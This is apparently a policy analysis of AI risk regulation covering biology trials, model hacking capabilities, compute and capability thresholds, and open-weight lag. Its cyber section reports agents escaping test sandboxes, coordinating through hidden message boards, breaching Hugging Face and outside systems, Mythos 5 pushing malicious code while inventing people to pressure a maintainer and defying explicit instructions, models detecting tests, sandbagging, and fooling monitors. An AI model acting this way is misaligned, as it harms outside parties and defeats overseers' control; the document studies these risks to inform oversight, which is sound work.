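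A regulator could argue that AI developers should have to prove safety, as drug companies do, but developers would find it harder to run a trial that settles the question. If a law in 2025 had required proof that a model did not double a novice's chance of success, the Active Site trial would not have provided it, because its estimate ranged up to 2.62 times the chance without a model. Every leading model of the time would have failed the requirement, even though the trial found no significant benefit. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many participants as Active Site had, and ruling out a doubling would take more.

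Time is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than cost. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, a small sum for a developer that spends hundreds of millions on a model. But the trial took a team of four over a year, and companies released four new frontier models while participants were in the laboratory. METR therefore proposes regular trials, perhaps twice a year, that would cover several models and help people interpret quicker tests.

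That schedule makes sense only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result. METR accepts that it doesn't work for irreversible releases. Doubt is therefore a much better reason to delay publishing a model's weights than to block a hosted model. Even for open weights, a law should specify what evidence would end the delay, or the delay would become a permanent ban on any model that scores well on a biology test.

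Uncertainty about biological danger can justify legally requiring providers of hosted models to have safeguards, keep records and check who gets unrestricted help with virology. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, proposes a national standard that would keep advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. The model would otherwise remain available to nearly everyone. Justifying a ban on the whole model would require evidence both that it helps attackers and that these measures fail.

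There is good reason to put such duties into law rather than leave them to companies. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The change may well have been an improvement, but a company that sets its own threshold can also relax it under commercial pressure.

### Results that would change minds

If novices with current models did much better in a repeat of the Active Site trial, people who think that models add little biological danger would have reason to reconsider. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result with clearer implications for policy. A rise of that size from 6.6% would mean that more than one in five novices completed the core tasks, and a trial as large as the original would probably detect it.

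People who think the danger is already serious should lower their estimate if a much larger trial ruled out even a doubling. The trial would have to use current models without safeguards and participants well trained in using them. Its result should matter more to people who worry about lone amateurs than to those who worry about skilled scientists and states. The second group would need a trial in which trained biologists attempted an unfamiliar but harmless project, some with a model and some without. METR warns that such trials will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

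Sceptics of the nuclear risk should take notice if experts with security clearances found that a model could greatly speed up uranium enrichment or help a state hide a plant from inspectors. They should worry much less about a model that could only design a better bomb.

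## Whether AI models raise the risk of serious cyberattacks

The US government first restricted particular models over hacking rather than biology, partly because a hacker can use code a model writes without needing a laboratory. Hacking ability is also easier to measure, because testers can have a model attack a copy of a real program and see, often within hours, whether it takes control. And by the spring of 2026, hackers had already used a commercial model against companies and government agencies.

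### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public when it announced the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day by Anthropic's engineers, compared it with Opus 4.6, the company's latest public model. Both models tried to turn flaws that have since been repaired in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs and Opus 4.6 of none.

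The model's hacking ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning; Anthropic had not trained it to hack. This is a good example of the unexpected capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues worried about in 2023. Novices could also use the ability. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working attack the next morning. This is an anecdote about software engineers at an AI company, not a trial, but nobody has reported equally clear evidence of AI helping novices in biology.

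The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

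AISI found that a later version finished the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the same version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. That simulation is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so it bears more directly on physical damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company-network attack in three of ten attempts.

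These networks were easier targets than most important networks. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The pace of improvement is a separate reason for concern. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster rate, though AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

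### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had caught hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them. They had falsely told Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic said with high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

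Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If labour were the only limit, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the hackers had to check its results. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm its account.

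The hackers relied mainly on existing tools, and the model saved them labour more than it gave them new abilities. So a review that tested only whether a model could find unknown flaws, which Claude models still did poorly in 2025, could well have cleared the one the hackers used.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

People chose the victims in the espionage campaign. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no one had told them to attack anything outside a test.

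OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, with the usual safeguards reduced and in a test environment that had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents (copies of a model working through long tasks) got out through software the environment depended on. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, which let them share discoveries that each was supposed to make alone. Some then looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems.

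Within a few days they had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family whose broad launch the administration had approved on 8 July, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public page.

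The agents gained nothing from this. The 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. In late May, some OpenAI staff had seen an agent using the message board and other agents getting onto the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models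 Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the disclosure brought new calls for curbs on AI.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was meant to attack, so it broke into the website of a real company with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad, but this is limited reassurance because only 9.2 million of them showed any sign of internet access.

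The clearest case of deception came in late July, when AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

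A mistake in some of AISI's instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. That explains part of the behaviour, but Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They replayed the episode in simulation with more and more evidence that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays. They think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they lacked the information about its training that would confirm this.

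### What a review before release could catch

Pre-release review is reasonably well suited to assessing the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks. Testers can measure how well the model hacks when told to, and whether its safeguards stop a stranger from using that ability. If the model hacks well and its safeguards are weak, officials can learn this before criminals do.

Pre-release review is much less useful against models that act on their own, because much of the danger arises before release or outside it. OpenAI would probably never have submitted its research model for the review in Executive Order 14409, since it had no reason to submit a model it wasn't going to release. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, but the behaviour that AISI discovered in Mythos 5, the same underlying model, became known about seven weeks later. Export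 controls are even less useful, since nobody sent a model anywhere in the Hugging Face incident.

Reviewers could test for such behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. A reviewer who had seen the figure for Mythos 5 in May would have had good reason to ask for changes.

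The low figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better in a setting it believed was real, since in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

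Testing models for hacking ability also carries a risk. All of these incidents happened during such tests, with safeguards off so that testers could see what the models could do. A law requiring these tests would lead to more of them, in more places. AISI is a capable laboratory, yet it let a model operate on the internet without anyone monitoring it in real time. Congress should ask how well CAISI or the Energy Department could contain a model before putting either in charge of testing.

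Controls on how developers run their models look more promising. OpenAI found that running the model in ChatGPT's normal set-up, with its standard instructions, could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team over a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody had switched monitoring on for these tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that evaluation before release is necessary but should not be the main control, and favours gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports and emergency power over internal use suit this kind of danger better than a release licence.

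Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

### The defenders' head start

Defenders want the same ability that makes these models dangerous, because a flaw has to be found before it can be repaired. OpenAI (2026) noted that Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct what had happened to its own systems. Carlini and colleagues compare models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a standard way to make software safer. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run too, but warn that attackers could gain at first if developers release models carelessly.

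Project Glasswing put that reasoning into practice by giving defenders the model before anyone else. Rose reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Anthropic separately used the model on open-source software and counted 6,202 such flaws. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real but only 62% were as severe as the model had judged. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be of high or critical severity.

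Outsiders could confirm very little of Anthropic's claims at first. An early count by the security firm VulnCheck found only one public vulnerability record that explicitly credited Glasswing. People who find a flaw normally keep it secret until there is a fix, so the low count doesn't show that the claims were inflated.

Repairs were much slower than discovery. By early June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them (6%), according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these maintainers are volunteers. Large software companies with paid security teams may have done better.

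A head start for defenders protects people only if defenders find the flaw an attacker would have used, the developer fixes it, and users install the fix, all before attackers get a similar model. Suppose defenders find 60% of those flaws, developers fix 80% of what defenders find, and users install 70% of the fixes. The head start then removes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the openings attackers would have had. If developers fix only 6% of what defenders find, it removes about 2.5%. Even finding every flaw would raise that only to about 4%, so paying for maintainers would then do far more good than finding more flaws.

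Publishing a fix can also make matters worse for anyone who is slow to install it, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Slow updating was already a problem without AI. Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped the WannaCry worm in March 2017, and two months later the worm still spread to more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals. Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working attacks, and a model that shortens this work from weeks to a night leaves a small hospital less time to update.

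The length of the head start depends mostly on competitors. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview within about a month, by early May, although OpenAI put safeguards on it. In AISI's cyber tests, open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to seven months behind leading closed models. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic gives maintainers up to 135 days, about four and a half months, before publishing the details of a flaw. A maintainer who took all of that time would finish the fix around when the first comparable open model appeared, leaving users no time to install it.

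There is a good case for delaying the wide release of a model that is far better at hacking than others, if people use the delay to fix vulnerable systems. The June directive's 18 days were too short for most of that work.

### Serious or catastrophic?

None of these incidents came near the bills' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The espionage campaign was a serious but familiar kind of crime. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained limited private data, and AISI found no harm.

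Cyberattacks have caused losses above the financial threshold in California's law without AI. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. But much of that was lost business and staff time, and the law counts damage to property, so it is debatable how much of the $10 billion would qualify.

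Mass deaths are harder to cause with a cyberattack than large financial losses. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it by hand within hours. To kill more than 50 people, an attack would probably have to keep the power off for days in extreme weather, disable many hospitals at once, or cause an industrial accident. The added danger from AI models is therefore more likely to meet the legal definition through financial losses than through deaths.

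AI models could raise the risk of serious cyberattacks by letting more groups attempt them. But such attacks may be rare for reasons other than a lack of skill. The most capable hackers work for governments, which have reason to fear retaliation, and criminals generally want their victims to survive and pay. A model therefore adds the most risk when it is used by a group that wants mass destruction but lacks the skill for it. A disaster could also happen by accident. NotPetya probably did far more damage outside Ukraine than its makers intended, and an AI agent trying to pass a test would not be deterred by the threat of retaliation.

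AISI plans to test models on networks with active monitoring and people responding to alarms, which would help settle how close models are to causing a catastrophe. If models regularly took over well-defended industrial systems under those conditions, people who consider the danger serious but not catastrophic should change their minds. Supporters of controls would have a much weaker case for treating hacking ability as catastrophic if models kept failing against ordinary defences.

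The other evidence will come from real attacks. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. If the pessimists are right, insurers' losses and the number of attacks through previously unknown flaws should then rise noticeably in 2027. A year without such a rise would count against the view that wide access to such a model quickly leads to disaster, though it would not rule out a rare one.

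## Whether tests and thresholds can identify the dangerous models

Researchers can spend months studying whether one model helps people make a virus or break into a network, but officials need a rule they can apply to every new model, including those nobody has tested yet. The rule must specify which models it covers and what test result would stop a release.

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act use training computation to determine what they cover, Executive Order 14409 uses measured hacking ability, and the FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with the developer's revenue and spending.

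### Why lawmakers count computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend computation as a threshold measure largely because officials can use it early. A developer can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. A law can therefore require good security during training. A cloud company can also check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods.

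Computation is also hard to fake. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without losing much of its other ability, but training it with less computation, without better methods, makes the whole model worse. Small organisations also fall below the threshold, since 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at 2024 prices and 10^25 about $7 million.

Heim and Koessler still call computation a very crude proxy for risk. More computation tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the protections. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise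 opposes basing high-stakes decisions directly on computation. SB 53 fits this advice fairly well, because crossing its threshold mainly obliges a developer to publish information. BIS's January 2025 rule relied more heavily on computation, using it to decide which weights a company needed permission to send abroad.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks compute thresholds are likely to fail even as a filter. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she points out that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. At the time, no model in public use had reached the American threshold. Small models were also beating much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, a model from 2022, despite having only 4.5% as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). This example shows that better data and methods can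 matter more than size. It is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because training a small model on enough data can still take a lot of computation.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year to cover a top percentile of new models, and would combine computation with several measures of performance. But a percentile threshold would cover the leading models even if none of them were dangerous, and it would stop covering a model once enough better ones appeared, although that model could still help someone make a pathogen.

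### What has changed since 2024

Developers now get much more out of a model by improving it after its main training and by letting it work longer on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computation at the time of use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it. This effect has limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. But a law that counted computation at the time of use would have to regulate each customer as well as the model.

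A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as one way to get comparable abilities while staying below a threshold. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training computation.

Heim and Koessler wanted laws to count only the compute used in the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That advice is less sound now that leading developers rely on later training to teach models to reason. SB 53, which counts fine-tuning, looks like the better design.

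More developers can now afford to train models above the old compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that 81 models would exceed 10^26 training operations and 165 would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028.

### How fast a fixed threshold decays

Each year, better data and methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion essay from the research group's newsletter, gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects older estimates of about threefold or fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, but it considers how little computation later developers need to match an ability that someone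 else has already reached.

If the saving is g-fold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / g^t after t years.

| Yearly saving | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

At the tenfold rate, the computation needed to train a model with the abilities of today's 10^26-operation models would fall below California's threshold almost at once and reach the EU's after a year. After three years, it would be a thousandth of the original amount and cost about $70,000 even at 2024 prices. If legislators chose 10^26 because of what such models could do in 2026, the law would by 2029 miss most new models with the same abilities.

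The bottom row is hard to believe, because a single Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, could carry out 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks at full speed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that the estimate depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks efficient by comparison.

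The tenfold row may also be too pessimistic by the third year, because some improvements save more on large training runs than on small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI's essay describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A saving measured on giant models may therefore shrink for someone training with a thousandth of the computation.

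A fixed threshold will still cover the leading models, because their developers keep spending more on computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. How much this helps depends on the danger. By 2029, defenders will have had three years to search their software with models as good as today's, so a cheap copy of a 2026 model should find fewer flaws that matter. A pathogen recipe won't become less dangerous in the same way unless vaccines and other defences improve. The threshold of 10^26 could therefore remain useful for reviewing hacking ability long after it stops being much use for biology.

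Lowering the threshold each year would help for a while, but the FRONTIER Act as drafted would not let officials do so. Heim and Koessler point out that there are also reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models above it are harmless or that it covers a growing number of small developers. A threshold of 10^23 would cover anyone with $70,000 to spend, and no agency could approve each of their models.

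### The developer's money

Revenue and spending are easy to audit and don't shrink when training methods improve. A rule based on them can also cover every model a rich company makes, including a small one trained by distillation. Such a rule is a sensible way to decide which companies can afford an annual audit.

A company's finances don't measure what its models can do. If two developers with similar revenue released equally capable models, but one had spent $1.1 billion on AI over three years and the other $900 million, only the first would have to publish a risk framework under the FRONTIER Act. A start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model for virology might spend far too little to meet any spending trigger.

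### What a capability test can establish

Of the three triggers, measured capability is the closest to the danger, and a developer can act on it before release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found large gains in programming and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

A test usually starts with a task, such as taking control of a copy of a real program. Testers connect the model to tools for running commands and keeping notes, limit its time and number of attempts, and count how often it succeeds. All of these choices affect the score. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a 98% chance in 200. A tester who stopped after ten would probably report that the model couldn't do the task, even though an attacker who made 200 attempts would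 very likely succeed.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability. Success proves that the model can do the task, but failure may only mean that the testers lacked the right tool, prompt or patience. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as five to 20 times more training computation. They therefore want testers to fine-tune the model and try to get the best performance they can from it.

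Models also increasingly notice that they are being tested. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August *Risk Report* that this awareness may be more common than it believes, and that its models may be better at acting covertly than it thinks. A model that recognises a test of its conduct can behave well until the test ends. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on similar tasks may bring out an ability that a model is hiding, but testers have no comparable remedy for a model that is hiding how it would behave.

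*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for a law that depends on test scores, because the models officials most want to restrict will be the hardest to measure.

The capability trigger in Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark, and the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that its criteria therefore won't go through the public consultation that usually precedes a federal standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. Publishing the questions would let developers train for them, but the government could still publish the abilities it tests for and the level that counts as dangerous.

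### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Outside evaluators have reached only limited conclusions, even with a developer's cooperation. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

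Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

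A finding that the risk is low because the models are weak becomes less reliable with each stronger model, so a regulator would have to reassess the risk at every release.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company and an evaluator with inside access can't settle whether a model has crossed the company's own threshold,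 a court will have trouble too.

A government authority could demand the confidential evidence, but the public would still have to take the authority's conclusions on trust. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because most companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to produce and publish far more evidence so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

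### Thirty days and a small staff

Thirty days is long enough for some tests but far too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Testers can run prepared hacking challenges in hours or days, and can put thousands of biology questions to a model even faster.

It may also be too short to test the safeguards. The Amazon finding about Fable 5 suggests that outsiders will try things that a few teams of testers haven't thought of.

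CAISI would have trouble using the 30 days fully. If each technical employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads, its $15 million budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. If companies released a frontier model every fortnight, as they did during the Active Site trial, CAISI would always have about two 30-day reviews under way, with 25 people on each. Splitting each team among hacking, biology, nuclear weapons, safeguards and the model's own conduct would leave five people per subject. They could run existing tests and check a developer's results, but would have little time to invent new tests or investigate a strange result. CAISI can borrow experts from the intelligence agencies and national laboratories, although Hooker described a severe shortage of people with AI experience throughout the government.

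Adding staff would help more than extending the wait. Officials could also test unfinished versions during training and use the last 30 days to confirm what they had found.

### Testing the model and its safeguards separately

A model may hack very well with its safeguards off and refuse every harmful request with them on. Ordinary customers would get the version that refuses, but a thief who copied the weights would get the dangerous one. Tests run only with the safeguards on can't show whether the model is unable to hack or is just refusing to, and tests run only with them off overstate how easily customers could misuse a well-protected service.

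Open-weight models should be judged by the test without safeguards, since users can remove the safeguards. A hosted model needs to be tested both with and without safeguards, and the test with safeguards needs repeating more often because the developer can change them in a day.

Reviewers, like China's regulator, also have to count the harmless requests that a product refuses. After Fable's return, Anthropic explained that its classifiers sort hacking-related requests into four groups. They should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. They should allow plainly defensive work, such as installing updates. Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, falls in between. Much of this low-risk work is within Anthropic's safety margin, which is wider for Fable than for earlier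 models.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

| Criterion | A mild case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | A novice finds a common type of flaw slightly faster than with free software | Experts quickly find grave flaws that no other public model can find |
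| Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One type of flaw | Most kinds of software and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work and skill with AI an attacker needs to use it | Days of careful prompting by someone who knows language models well | Almost none, because the model does the work |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of it | A specialist took months to find it and told only the developer | Someone has posted it on a public forum |

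The mild case would probably be rated CJS-1, or low. The severe case would get the highest score on every criterion, so it would be rated CJS-4. Reviewers can raise the final level, for example when a developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

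Measuring against current tools makes sense for one jailbreak at a time, but it works poorly when several companies' models have the same weakness. If three public models could all find the same serious flaw after a jailbreak, each company could cite the other two as existing tools and claim that its own model added nothing. Adding up the scores is also a problem, because a technique known only to a foreign intelligence service would score low on discoverability, which would lower its total, even though that service may be the attacker officials fear most.

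The scale would still have improved the argument over Fable in June, because officials and Anthropic could have debated a capability-gain score backed by tests instead of whether the word "jailbreak" justified a worldwide control. But the scale covers only hacking and includes no guidance on what level the government should tolerate.

### How much proof a licence should require

A licence that required unbreakable safeguards would amount to a ban, and no amount of testing could prove that a developer had met the standard. If 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000. But that could still mean up to 1,000 successes in a million attempts by the public. To show that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million failures in a row. Real attackers are also harder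 to stop than this calculation implies, because they learn from one another's failures.

A better licence would require the developer to prove a narrower claim, such as that a biology graduate with 200 hours and an ordinary account couldn't get working instructions for any virus on an official list. Testers could try to refute the claim by seeking those instructions under the same limits. A claim this specific would also address much of Cotra's complaint about vagueness.

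The law would then have to specify how sure the authority must be. Suppose Anthropic had needed a licence for its July models, and the decision had depended on METR's October review. If the authority had only to find that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was more likely than not to be low, METR's best guess would have been enough. If the developer had to rule out misalignment with confidence, the authority would have had to refuse the licence on the basis of the same review.

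For hosted models, the lower standard is reasonable if the developer can also show that it would notice misuse quickly and could withdraw the model within hours. Publishing weights needs stronger proof, which should address what the model can do without safeguards. In both cases, the approval should state what new evidence would reopen it, such as a CJS-3 jailbreak or a new tool that greatly raises the model's test scores.

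## Whether controls work when others can build similar models

Even with perfect tests, the US government could restrict only the models within its reach. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model a few months later, anyone denied the American model can download the Chinese one instead. A control therefore mainly delays access, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

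### How far behind the open models are

In hacking ability, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one score. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165 and the leading closed models 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

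*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The two figures differ partly because Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, after Epoch's comparison. The lag also grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and GLM-5.3 was probably four or five months behind when Z.ai released it in August.

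Open models' lag also depends on which ability is measured. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag in general ability at four months, shorter than its October figure for hacking. General scores may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, and many buy data for the benchmarks where they are behind, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

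For controls aimed at hackers, the most useful number is how far open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking ability when they are released. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag at four months for short tasks and just under seven for long simulated attacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI warns against applying these figures to other abilities, so they provide little evidence about the lag in biology.

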